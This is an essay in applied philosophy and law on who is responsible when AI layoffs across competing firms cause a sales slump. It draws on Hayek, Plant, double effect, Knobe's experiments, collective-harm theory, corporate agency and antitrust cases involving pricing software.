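In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper criticised what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the belief that explaining a war, a shortage or mass unemployment means finding the people who wanted and planned it. He thought this belief came from religion, with monopolists or capitalists taking the place of the gods people once blamed. Popper accepted that people conspire, but argued that they seldom get what they planned, and that the main task of the social sciences is to trace the results that nobody intended. In his example, someone who urgently wants to buy a house in a particular district doesn't want prices there to rise, but tends to raise them by entering the market.

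Popper's warning is useful here because people often try to work out who intended a harm by asking who benefits from it. In the worst version of the ten-firm case, none of the firms benefits. The company that sold them the AI may make money, but that doesn't show that it arranged the slump.

Still, a general suspicion of conspiracy theories can't settle a particular case. Nozick calls an account that uncovers a design behind apparently unrelated events a *hidden-hand explanation*, and some of these explanations are true. For example, companies do sometimes fix prices, and investigators find out by reading their messages.

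Nozick also raises a harder case, in which an institution's founders design the incentives so that people pursuing their own ends will produce a certain pattern. The founders can see the pattern, but the people inside the institution can't. Nobody wrote company law to make AI adoption shrink everyone's sales, so the slump has no such designer. But legislators can read forecasts, and if they then leave the rules as they are, the outcome depends partly on their choice.

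### Bad but not unjust

If an invisible-hand explanation of the slump is correct, and no firm secretly hoped for the slump, then no one aimed at it. Hayek drew a moral conclusion from explanations of this kind, arguing in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that an outcome nobody intended can be bad but cannot be unjust.

*Just Markets* (Plant, 2013) illustrates Hayek's reasoning with cabbages. If rain makes one gardener's cabbages flourish and the sun burns another's, the second gardener is unlucky but has nobody to accuse. Hayek saw poverty in a free market the same way. Each exchange is a deliberate act and is unjust if it involves coercion or fraud, but nobody decides the overall distribution of income. That distribution is like the final score of a game, which is fair as long as the players kept to the rules. An essay on the economics site Econlib applies this reasoning to losing a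 job in a pure market economy. It compares the worker to the playwright Ödön von Horváth, who was killed by a falling branch in Paris in 1938.

Hayek's own wording is less sweeping. Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, points out that Hayek first allows that a state of affairs can be unjust if we hold someone responsible "for bringing it about or allowing it to come about". Two pages later, Hayek says an inequality can be unjust only if it is the "intended or foreseen result of somebody's actions". Lister sees a leap of logic, because someone might have had a duty to prevent or correct the inequality without having intended it. In another passage, which the free-market publication Mises Wire quotes, Hayek says that a state of affairs "which nobody can change" cannot be just or unjust.

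Neither exemption covers the loss in the layoff model, because the firms foresee it and a government could reduce it with a tax. So Hayek's criterion, as he worded it in these passages, doesn't exempt the loss from judgement. His argument is stronger for real firms that didn't foresee the loss.

### Plant's reply

In *The Neo-liberal State* (2010), the political philosopher Raymond Plant grants for the sake of argument that nobody intends market outcomes. He replies that people can be responsible for results they didn't intend but could reasonably have foreseen. His example is manslaughter, which would not be a crime if people were responsible only for deaths they intended.

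Plant thinks that Hayek's allies can't deny that market outcomes are foreseeable, because they have been predicting them for decades. They have argued that extending markets will bring lower prices and greater efficiency, and that a freer market in private renting will bring more homes to rent. Plant also predicts that people who enter a market with the fewest skills and the least money will generally leave it with the least. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that a butcher who sells meat can predict that the customer will benefit too, and that trade would be hard to sustain if people couldn't make such predictions.

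The manslaughter comparison is weaker than the argument about predictions, because someone guilty of manslaughter has caused a particular death, while none of the ten firms causes the slump alone. Plant infers a collective responsibility for market outcomes. We can't use the comparison to determine which firm did wrong, or how much.

Plant also argues that the origin of a harm doesn't settle whether it involves injustice. In an example he takes from Sen, a storm blows a toddler into a flooded gutter, and a passer-by who could easily pull the child out walks on. Nobody intended the storm, but the passer-by has still acted unjustly. Plant concludes that justice depends on how people respond to a situation, and he insists that the market is a human creation and therefore "alterable". Someone who agrees with Hayek that only human conduct can be unjust could accept the toddler example, since walking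 past is human conduct. By the same reasoning, it could be unjust to leave a slump alone even if nobody intended it.

### What Hayek's defenders answer

The Catholic writer Michael Novak replied that foresight matters only if one can foresee a specific result for an identified person. Plant answered that nobody defends a freer rental market by naming the tenants who will gain, so its critics don't need to name the losers. AI layoffs partly meet Novak's condition anyway, because each employer knows whom it is dismissing, though not which of them will fail to find other work.

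Feser (1997), in *Hayek on Social-Justice*, complains that critics have not dealt seriously with Hayek's case. *Hayek, social justice, and the market*, a reply to the political theorist David Johnston, defends the claim that an injustice requires an agency responsible for it. This claim is a problem for anyone who calls a slump unjust without saying who wronged whom. The philosopher Iris Marion Young tried to solve the problem by sharing responsibility among everyone who takes part in an unjust structure. It is less of a problem for Plant, who can hold citizens and the governments they elect responsible because they can change the rules.

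A more practical defence is that governments can't impose a fair distribution without destroying the market. Lister thinks this was Hayek's real argument. A market uses facts that only particular people in particular situations know, and an authority that assigned everyone a fair income would have to override those people's decisions. That is a serious objection to setting individual incomes, but not to changing a general rule. Lister cites the political philosopher David Miller, who notes that laws against job discrimination and price-fixing change market outcomes without abolishing the market. A tax on automation that applied equally to every firm would work the same way.

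Some people sympathetic to Hayek have made concessions. Haeffele and Storr, of George Mason University, write that a thorough critique of social justice must deal with rules that predictably favour some people over others. The Econlib essay accepts that once some government interventions are unjust, the resulting pattern of incomes is partly unjust too. Few economies are free of unjust interventions, so the comparison with the falling branch rarely applies in full.

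Hayek wanted the state to guarantee a minimum income outside the market, and he accepted that people might feel a "clear moral duty" to help those who can't help themselves. Plant finds this inconsistent with Hayek's rejection of social justice. Hayek argued that guaranteeing everyone a minimum income is different from trying to correct people's relative shares. In the layoff model, benefits count as recovered pay, so a high enough minimum income could turn the firms' joint loss into a gain, if the taxes that funded it didn't reduce spending in the sector. People who agree with Hayek that the slump is bad but not unjust can therefore still support measures to reduce it.

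Plant's argument makes citizens and legislators answerable for rules they could change. It doesn't settle whether a finance director who read the forecast, believed it and approved the layoffs is also answerable, and neither does the fact that the director wasn't aiming for a slump.

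## The view that people who foresee the harm share responsibility for it

A finance director who believes the forecast and approves the layoffs anyway doesn't want a slump, but many people would still hold the director partly to blame for it. People often blame someone who foresaw a harm, even if that person didn't want it. A landlord who knows that a boiler leaks gas and leaves it alone to save money is to blame even if he wished his tenants well. The director also had a choice and knew what it would do to others. Some chief executives have publicly forecast large AI layoffs, so they can hardly claim they didn't know.

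But the landlord could have prevented the harm by himself, while the director could not have prevented the slump. This matters more than the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect seems at first to favour the director, since it permits some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. But lack of intent is only one of its conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a traditional Catholic version with four:

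1. The act itself must be good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent must not want the bad effect, and should avoid it if there is another way to get the good effect.
3. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect must be important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

So a doctor can't defend giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain by saying that the death was only a side effect.

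Replacing staff with software is morally neutral in itself, and the director would be glad to save the money without a slump. The fall in the sector's sales isn't a means to the saving either, because the firm would save just as much if sales didn't fall. The worker's lost wage is harder to separate from the saving.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In the first numerical example of the layoff model, where AI costs 70% of the wage, a firm that automates a task gains 0.265 of a wage, while its rivals lose 0.315 and the worker loses 0.7. Some of the rivals' loss may go to the remaining customers as lower prices, but the worker's loss alone is more than twice the firm's gain. Adding up money is a crude test of proportion, though it probably favours the firm, since a dollar usually matters more to someone who has just lost a job. The result also depends on how much of their pay laid-off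 workers recover through re-employment. If they recovered 90%, the worker would lose 0.1 and the rivals 0.045, and the firm's gain of 0.295 would be about twice the total harm.

Many defenders of the doctrine add a duty to keep the foreseen harm as small as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. An employer could retrain people, pay generous severance or automate only as staff leave. A director who never considered such measures would fail this duty even if the benefits of the layoffs outweighed the harm.

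### Virtual certainty in court

English law lets juries find intent when a defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain, a rule known as *oblique intention*. The leading case is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. A man had killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter. As LawTeacher's *R v Woollin* explains, they thought the judge's wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they confirmed virtual certainty as the test.

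Virtual certainty is a demanding standard. In an exercise from Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, a man sets fire to someone's house to frighten him, and the victim dies. The suggested answer is that the man probably didn't intend to kill, because death wasn't virtually certain.

Suppose a manager lays off 50 clerks knowing that every rival is about to do the same. It is virtually certain that the clerks will lose these wages and that some spending will disappear with them, but not that any particular clerk will stay poor. The slump may also be virtually certain, but not as a result of this manager's own decision, which is what the test concerns. An English lawyer who borrowed the test from criminal law could say at most that the manager obliquely intended the firm's own share of the loss.

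### The chairman who didn't care

Ordinary speakers are less cautious than English judges. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) had 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two stories, chosen at random, and asked them about the company chairman in it. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

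Eighty-two percent of the people who read about the harm said that the chairman had caused it intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he had helped the environment intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories.

Knobe suspected that people might have special ideas about companies and pollution, so he ran a second experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the order moves them into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the other, it moves them out of the line of fire, and 70% said he did not do so intentionally.

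Participants also rated how much blame or praise the man deserved, from 0 to 6. Blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame may explain their use of the word "intentional".

Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with participants in many countries, found the same asymmetry, but the explanation is still in dispute. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and regard accepted costs as intentional. Someone who pays an extra dollar for a drink pays it intentionally, even if he doesn't care about the dollar. Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, proposes that knowingly breaking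 a norm is enough to break it intentionally, whereas following a norm intentionally requires some concern for it.

These explanations suggest different verdicts on the finance director. If Machery is right, we should expect people to say that the director caused the lost sales intentionally, because the director accepted them in order to get the savings. If Holton is right, the answer depends on whether people think there is a norm against replacing staff when software is cheaper, and many people in business would deny it. Knobe's chairman is also openly indifferent, so we can't tell from his case how people would judge a director who regretted the harm and tried to limit it.

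People seem to judge groups similarly. In *The Group Knobe Effect* (2019), Michael and Szigeti found that participants were more likely to say that a group had intended a side effect when the effect was harmful, even when asked about the group itself and not its members.

Such experiments can't show that the chairman really intended the harm, and Knobe says that ordinary language isn't a "court of final appeal" on this. But they complicate both sides of the argument about layoffs. If people call a harm intentional partly because they already disapprove of it, that label can't be an independent reason to disapprove. Someone who approves of automation may likewise be too quick to call the slump a mere side effect.

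### One firm among many

Even if the director is answerable for what the firm does, the firm causes only a small part of the slump. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) examines several cases in which each person's contribution seems too small to matter. In the most famous, the *harmless torturers*, a thousand people each turn a dial by one notch. One notch changes the electric current too little for the victim to feel, but a thousand notches put him in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without that one turn.

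Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He first proposed that the group that together causes the harm is the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. This excludes irrelevant bystanders. But suppose that a slump occurs if at least nine of ten firms automate, and all ten do. Any two firms could have prevented it by holding back, so there are 45 smallest groups and no reason to choose one over another. Parfit recognised that cases like this needed a further principle. According to Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, he later admitted that his further principles left out the acts he wanted to include.

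Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to avoid appealing to groups. He points out that an act that probably makes no difference may have a small chance of making a large difference. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. The same reasoning applies to jobs. Suppose that for every 25 office jobs a town loses, one shop closes and five shop workers lose their jobs.

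If the town loses 67 office jobs, two shops close. They would also have closed if it had lost 66, so no single job made the difference. If the town loses 75, three shops close, and an employer who had kept one more person would have saved the third. An employer who has no idea what the total will be should assume a 1 in 25 chance that it will be a multiple of 25. An employer who cuts one office job should therefore expect to eliminate 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2, of a shop job as well, and one who cuts ten should expect to eliminate two shop jobs.

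This argument works only if the employer has no idea how close the total is to a threshold. Kagan accepts that someone who knew the others' exact total, and knew it was far from a threshold, would do no harm by adding one more. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, uses this point against Kagan, Parfit and others who rely on expected consequences. Real supply chains have buffers, and shops have savings and credit, so people may have good reason to believe that they are far from any threshold. The expected harm is then much smaller than the average harm.

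The case of the torturers is harder for Kagan, because the victim seems to have not even a small chance of feeling any single turn of the dial. Kagan replies that the case is impossible as described. With the dial at zero, the victim says he isn't in pain. If he could never feel the difference between one setting and the next, he would have to give the same answer at setting 1, at setting 2 and so on up to 1,000, where he is in agony. So he must be able to feel at least one of the turns.

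Nefsky objects that this argument has the form of an ancient paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet taking enough grains doesn't. She thinks an unsolved paradox can't prove that there is a sharp threshold. When villagers overfish a lake, for example, there may be no single fish whose loss makes a healthy stock unhealthy. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that only the word "healthy" is vague, and that around the fuzzy boundary each lost fish, or every few, leaves the stock slightly worse. Gunnemyr argues in *Making a vague difference* (2024) that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that nobody may be able to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it might do no harm that counts.

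The harm from layoffs is easier to assess than the harm from torture because lost income can be counted. Suppose each of the ten firms in the first numerical example automates 100 tasks, and let one wage be the pay for one task. Together the firms remove 700 wages' worth of income and 350 wages' worth of sales. If one firm automates none of its tasks, the losses fall to 630 and 315. Most of the slump still happens, but people keep 70 wages' worth of income that they would have lost, so one firm's choice makes a difference even without a theory of thresholds.

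Some firms' choices may still make no difference to a particular result, such as whether a large factory in the region closes. Nefsky argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016) that an act can help to bring about an outcome even when the outcome would be the same without it. A voter in a large election, for example, reasonably sees their vote as progress towards a candidate's victory, though it almost certainly won't decide who wins. In her view, the duty to help in such cases is *imperfect*, which means that people meet it by acting on it often enough. Nobody could then condemn a firm for one round of layoffs alone, but a firm that had automated at every opportunity for ten years would be much harder to defend.

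### Many hands

Responsibility is also spread out inside each firm. A consultant recommends the software, a manager lists the jobs it could replace, the finance director approves the saving, and the board signs it off. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues that individuals can be responsible for an outcome even in large organisations, provided they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

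Thompson rejects two common excuses a finance director might use. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause of harm if, with no other sufficient cause present, the harm would not have happened without it. The other excuse is "I had no choice", which usually means that every option was unpleasant. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still chooses. Competition likewise limits a director's options, but the director is still responsible for choosing among those realistically available.

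Thompson admits that even after investigators have found everyone who made a mistake, the harm may still be far larger than all the individual faults added together. He recommends appointing particular people to watch for defects in an organisation's structure and to correct or report them, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. That could work within one firm. But the ten firms have no common management to appoint such a person, so a government or regulator would have to do the job.

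The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers another way to connect people to a harm that none of them caused alone. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in its project. Nefsky describes his theory with the example of a picnic. While one friend fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The first friend did nothing wrong, but the two were having a picnic together, so both owe the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost.

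Kutz's theory fits the people inside one firm, who work together on a plan to cut costs, but not ten rivals, who have no joint project. Kutz treats such cases separately, as "unstructured" harms. Nefsky adds that accountability of this kind doesn't show that anyone ought to have acted differently, since the friend with the drinks had no reason to.

A looser idea of complicity might cover the rivals. Katz, writing about consumers, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a company's wrongdoing even when the wrong would have happened without it. Nefsky would require more than a causal contribution, because she thinks some causal contributions are superfluous and give nobody a reason to act.

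### Responsibility for changing the rules

Iris Marion Young's idea of shared responsibility separates responsibility from blame. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she bases obligations of justice on the social and economic processes that connect people, even across borders. Her best-known example is the clothing industry, where factory workers suffer long hours, low pay and dangerous conditions. Their employers depend on exporters, who depend on multinational brands, and each firm in the chain believes it is close to the margin in a very competitive market.

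Under Young's *social connection model*, people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this responsibility as political rather than moral or legal, and notes that it can fall on shoppers who do nothing wrong when they buy clothes.

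On this model, a firm that automates can have a duty to help prevent the slump without being guilty of anything. It might meet that duty by supporting a tax on automation or paying into a retraining fund. The model fits the ten firms better than Kutz's does, because it doesn't require a joint project.

Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. The layoff case gives this some support. A café that uses an AI booking system takes part in the process but can do almost nothing about it, while a pension fund with shares in all ten firms might be able to do a great deal without automating any jobs. Power to change the outcome seems at least as important to responsibility as a causal connection to it.

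In *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice?*, Bziuk (2025) thinks Young separated political from legal responsibility too sharply. Using the oil company Shell and climate change as the main example, Bziuk argues that courts could apply Young's model to corporations. That would make the model more effective, but it would also bring back the question of fault that Young had tried to set aside.

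### What a firm could be blamed for

The most serious objection to blaming the director is that the firm can't prevent the slump by not automating, since automating is every rival's dominant strategy. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues more generally that if everyone else is certain to cause a collective harm whatever one person does, that person gains nothing by trying to cooperate, and the fault lies with the others.

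All ten firms can make this objection, so each would be blaming nine others that have the same excuse. The objection also assumes that a firm that can't prevent the slump can't prevent any harm, which is false in the layoff model. Automating is a dominant strategy only for a director who considers just the firm's own profit. For a director who gave equal weight to the losses of workers and rivals, holding back would be better whatever the other firms did, because each task left to a worker saves others far more than it costs the firm. The director can therefore be blamed for the firm's own share of the loss, though not for the whole slump.

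The reply fails if someone else would cause that share too. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this *pre-emption*. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist, is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. Kagan's argument about small chances doesn't apply here, because George's refusal would change who does the research without making it any less likely to happen. Venkatesh applies the same reasoning to Young's clothing firms. A manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher rival, and the harm would continue.

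How far this excuses the director depends on the market. In the basic layoff model, a firm that keeps its staff also keeps its share of sales, and its rivals automate no more than they otherwise would, so its restraint protects its workers' incomes. If AI produces more than people do, automated rivals take some of the firm's customers, and part of the harm happens anyway. If the firm would soon go bankrupt, holding back would only delay its workers' job losses.

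A director in that last position could fairly say that restraint by one firm would be useless, but that would not excuse opposing a rule that restrained all ten. In the first numerical example, such a rule would leave every firm better off than if they all automated. If the director lobbied against it, the firm would be helping to preserve the competition that it claimed left it no choice.

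## The view that a firm can have intentions but a market cannot

If one of the ten firms lobbied against a rule to limit automation, newspapers would report that the firm opposed it. The report could be true even if some of the firm's directors had argued for the rule and lost the vote. Many philosophers take such reports literally. On their view, a firm could intend a slump, but a market could not, because it has no procedures for forming goals.

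### How a vote becomes a company's decision

The philosopher Peter French gave the classic argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He wrote that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart that fixes who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules that determines which decisions count as the company's own. In his example, three Gulf Oil executives read reports from lower down the hierarchy and then vote on whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Because the rules authorise them to settle the matter by voting, the same event is both three people voting and Gulf Oil making a decision.

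The executives' reasons can differ from the company's. Suppose one votes to join the cartel to please a friend and another because he wants the meeting to end. If joining fits the company's established policy of protecting its profits, French would still say that Gulf Oil joined intentionally and for that reason.

French contrasted companies with crowds. Critics answered that the two differ only in degree, since a crowd can have leaders and a small company may have hardly any formal structure. They may be right that there is no sharp boundary, but a firm with a board and a budget still differs greatly from a market, which has neither.

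### Three directors and one forecast

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who set out their theory of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011), rely on a different argument. It starts from a problem with adding up people's judgements. Suppose that a firm's three directors vote on three propositions about the coming year:

| | Our rivals will automate | If they automate, our sales will fall | Our sales will fall |
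|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent. B expects the rivals to automate but thinks customers will keep buying. C agrees that widespread automation would hurt sales but doesn't expect it to happen. Yet the three majority answers contradict each other. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

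The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the last proposition, in which case it forecasts steady sales. Or it can vote on the first two and draw the conclusion from them. Its official forecast is then a fall in sales, which only A believes. A board that has to justify its forecasts to shareholders might well choose the second method, because it gives reasons for the forecast.

A group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a board's three directors agree that a slump will happen if and only if three conditions all hold: rivals automate, laid-off workers are slow to find jobs, and the central bank does nothing. Each director doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so every condition wins two votes out of three. If the board bases its forecast on those votes, it will predict a slump that none of its directors expects.

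In 2002, List and Pettit considered voting rules that count all members equally and decide each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. They proved that, for connected propositions like those in the table, no such rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of views that consistent members might hold. A group can avoid this problem by letting one person decide everything or, as the board does, by deriving some of its answers from its other answers. If it derives them, its judgements still depend on its members' votes, but nobody can work out the group's view of a proposition just by counting who believes it.

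This matters for foresight because a firm could record a forecast of a slump and budget for it while every director privately expected good sales. An investigator who asked only about the directors' beliefs would conclude that nobody had foreseen the slump.

### From one firm to a whole market

A firm easily meets List's three conditions for an intentional agent. Its accounts and forecasts represent how things are, its budget and strategy set goals, and its managers can act on both by hiring, firing and buying software in its name. But a firm that forecasts the slump intends it only if its strategy depends on the slump happening.

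A trade association for all ten firms would be an agent too. It would have a board, adopt positions and pay lobbyists to defend them, so it could intend to block a tax on automation. But it couldn't dismiss clerks at the member firms. If the members gave it power over their staffing, it would be close to the single manager who runs all the firms in the layoff model.

Firms that buy software from the same vendor are harder to classify. The vendor is a company with intentions of its own, but sharing a supplier doesn't make its customers a group agent. Whether they form one depends largely on how the software works. If it advises each firm separately on raising that firm's profit, the ten firms still have ten goals and make ten sets of decisions. But a program that received every firm's private data and automatically set all ten firms' prices to maximize their joint profit would meet all three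 conditions at the level of the whole sector, even if the firms' managers had never spoken to each other.

An open market doesn't meet these conditions. Nothing in the ten-firm market forms a goal for total sales or acts to reach it, although prices reflect much information. List also excludes the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain their movements. He excludes workers on strike too, because the individual strikers are still the ones who act, even if they may share an intention.

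The layoff model is one way to check this. In its milder version, the ten firms automate 66.5% of their tasks, although automating 35% would maximise their joint profit. Treating each firm as a profit-seeking agent therefore predicts the result correctly, but treating the whole sector as one does not. This comparison can't rule out that the sector behaves as though it were maximising something other than its profit.

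### Is a firm's intention only a manner of speaking?

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez thinks that a company's "intention" is a figure of speech. As Fourie explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Velasquez holds that every corporate act begins with some member of the company, and that only a conscious mind literally has beliefs and purposes. We can describe a company as if it had them, either by analogy with a person or because the law requires it.

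List replies that the social sciences can't do without such descriptions. An economist predicts how a firm will react to a tax by assuming that it wants profit, usually without knowing who sits on its board. List argues that if we can't explain a company's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has them, the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in electromagnetic fields. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

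The political theorist Moen doubts that groups are so predictable, because their members can act strategically. Suppose director B wants the board to forecast steady sales and knows that it will base the forecast on its votes about the premises. B can falsely vote that the rivals won't automate. The board then adopts that belief by two votes to one, although two of its three directors think it is false. To predict this, an observer needs to know what B wants, and treating the board as a single agent doesn't help.

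Moen's objection casts doubt on claims about what a firm believed, since its records may reflect a struggle among its directors. It matters less to the prediction that a firm will cut costs, because most boards want to. Some critics accept that a small group such as a board can be an agent but deny that a company with thousands of employees can.

The dispute with Velasquez is partly about what "intention" means. If intending requires consciousness, no company has ever intended anything. But a company can meet List's three conditions without being conscious. The two accounts differ only on firms, because neither implies that a market has intentions.

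There is also a practical reason to hold companies responsible as well as the people in them. List describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, but no individual's share of legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. Blaming the company could fill what List calls a responsibility gap without excusing individuals. He would still hold people responsible if they knowingly carried out the company's decision, authorised it or designed the organisation badly.

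### How courts find a company's state of mind

The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because of how English law attributed mental states to companies. Prosecutors had to find the necessary fault in one person senior enough to count as the company's directing mind, and they couldn't. In 2007 Parliament created an offence of corporate manslaughter that depends instead on how senior management organised the company's activities.

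US federal courts have used a broader rule since 1909. If an employee commits a crime while doing the job, at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too, and the employee's state of mind counts as the company's. The Model Penal Code's rule is narrower for many offences, because it requires that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime.

Both American rules start with a guilty person, but under the *collective knowledge doctrine* courts can sometimes find a firm guilty without one by adding up what its employees know. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and on 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement,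 a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

Suppose one of a firm's economists knows how layoffs reduce spending, a sales manager knows what rivals are planning, and the personnel department knows how many clerks will lose their jobs. Under this doctrine, the firm might know that a slump was coming even if no employee had put the facts together.

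The doctrine combines employees' knowledge, but it doesn't turn a hundred innocent employees who each know one fact into a company with a harmful purpose. In the bank's case, prosecutors also had to prove wilfulness, which the jury could find in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Other courts have been wary of the doctrine, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to let plaintiffs use it to prove that a contractor had knowingly defrauded the government. Courts also combine knowledge only within one company, so no rule lets a judge treat what ten rivals know as the market's knowledge.

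None of this proves that companies literally have minds. Fourie notes that legal personhood is a formal device for giving something rights and duties, and that some legal systems extend it to natural features. A court can treat a river as a person without claiming that it has intentions. Still, courts must decide whose knowledge and acts count as a company's, and they can use its internal organisation to do so.

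### When software makes the decision

These rules work badly when no employee makes the decision. Suppose a firm's AI system forecasts that the firm's planned layoffs will depress local spending, but still selects which clerks to dismiss and sends out the notices. If nobody read the forecast, a court can't attribute any one employee's knowledge to the firm or add up what several employees knew.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies could escape liability in this way as they moved decisions from employees to algorithms. He proposed that courts sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. He borrowed the idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he learns in a notebook and consults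 it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that this makes the notebook part of his mind.

The comparison also suggests a limit on what a firm knows. A company stores huge amounts of data that no person or system uses, and it would be odd to say that the company knows all of it. Otto's notebook counts because he relies on it. By that standard, the firm knew about the fall in spending if its system used the forecast to plan the layoffs, but not if the forecast was stored and never used.

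In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis suggested treating an algorithm somewhat like an employee. The company that controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it would be responsible for its conduct. This test is simple to apply when a firm builds and runs its own system. With rented software, the vendor may have most of the control while the customer gets most of the benefit, and both might be responsible.

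### Why antitrust law requires an agreement

Competition law distinguishes a group that acts together from a set of firms that merely act alike. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Ten firms violate it if they agree on a price, but not if each separately charges the same price after watching the others, even if customers pay just as much. Lawyers call the second situation *conscious parallelism*.

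Donald Turner, who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended this distinction in 1962. He argued that a firm with few competitors can't set a sensible price without considering how they will respond, so a court that banned parallel pricing would be ordering firms to behave irrationally.

Parallel conduct can still be evidence of an agreement, and courts look for further signs of one, such as secret meetings or behaviour that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. A firm that raises its price alone risks losing customers, so a sudden large increase by all ten firms may need explaining. Simultaneous AI layoffs need no such explanation, because in the layoff model automating is profitable for a firm whatever its rivals do. An antitrust lawyer would be far more suspicious of an agreement to automate less.

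If plaintiffs prove that competitors agreed to fix prices, the law holds the firms jointly liable. Courts don't ask whether the firms meant to harm anyone or how the agreement affected the market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once ordered makers of petrol additives to stop pricing practices that each had adopted separately, without an agreement, and that together seemed to weaken competition. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 1984, saying that the FTC needed at least some evidence of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. The FTC might be able to show this of a firm that automated to ruin its rivals, but a firm that automated to save on wages would have an obvious business reason.

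### Las Vegas hotels and American landlords

Pricing software makes it harder to tell parallel conduct from an agreement. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude. The lawsuits so far mostly concern the simpler case of competitors taking advice from the same vendor.

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a federal appeals court ruling from August 2025 published by FindLaw, concerns competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed software from a company called Cendyn. The software recommends room prices at least once a day. Guests sued, saying it had made rooms more expensive. They alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations, and hotels could also set the software to post its prices automatically.

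The guests lost because they didn't show an agreement among the hotels. They had first alleged one, but on appeal they dropped that claim and argued instead that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn together restrained trade. The court answered that buying the same advice doesn't remove the incentive to compete. It imagined a research firm telling several hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino. The hotels might all start charging for a late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others. The hotels had also adopted the software over about ten years, starting with Caesars in 2004, which looks more like separate purchases than a joint plan.

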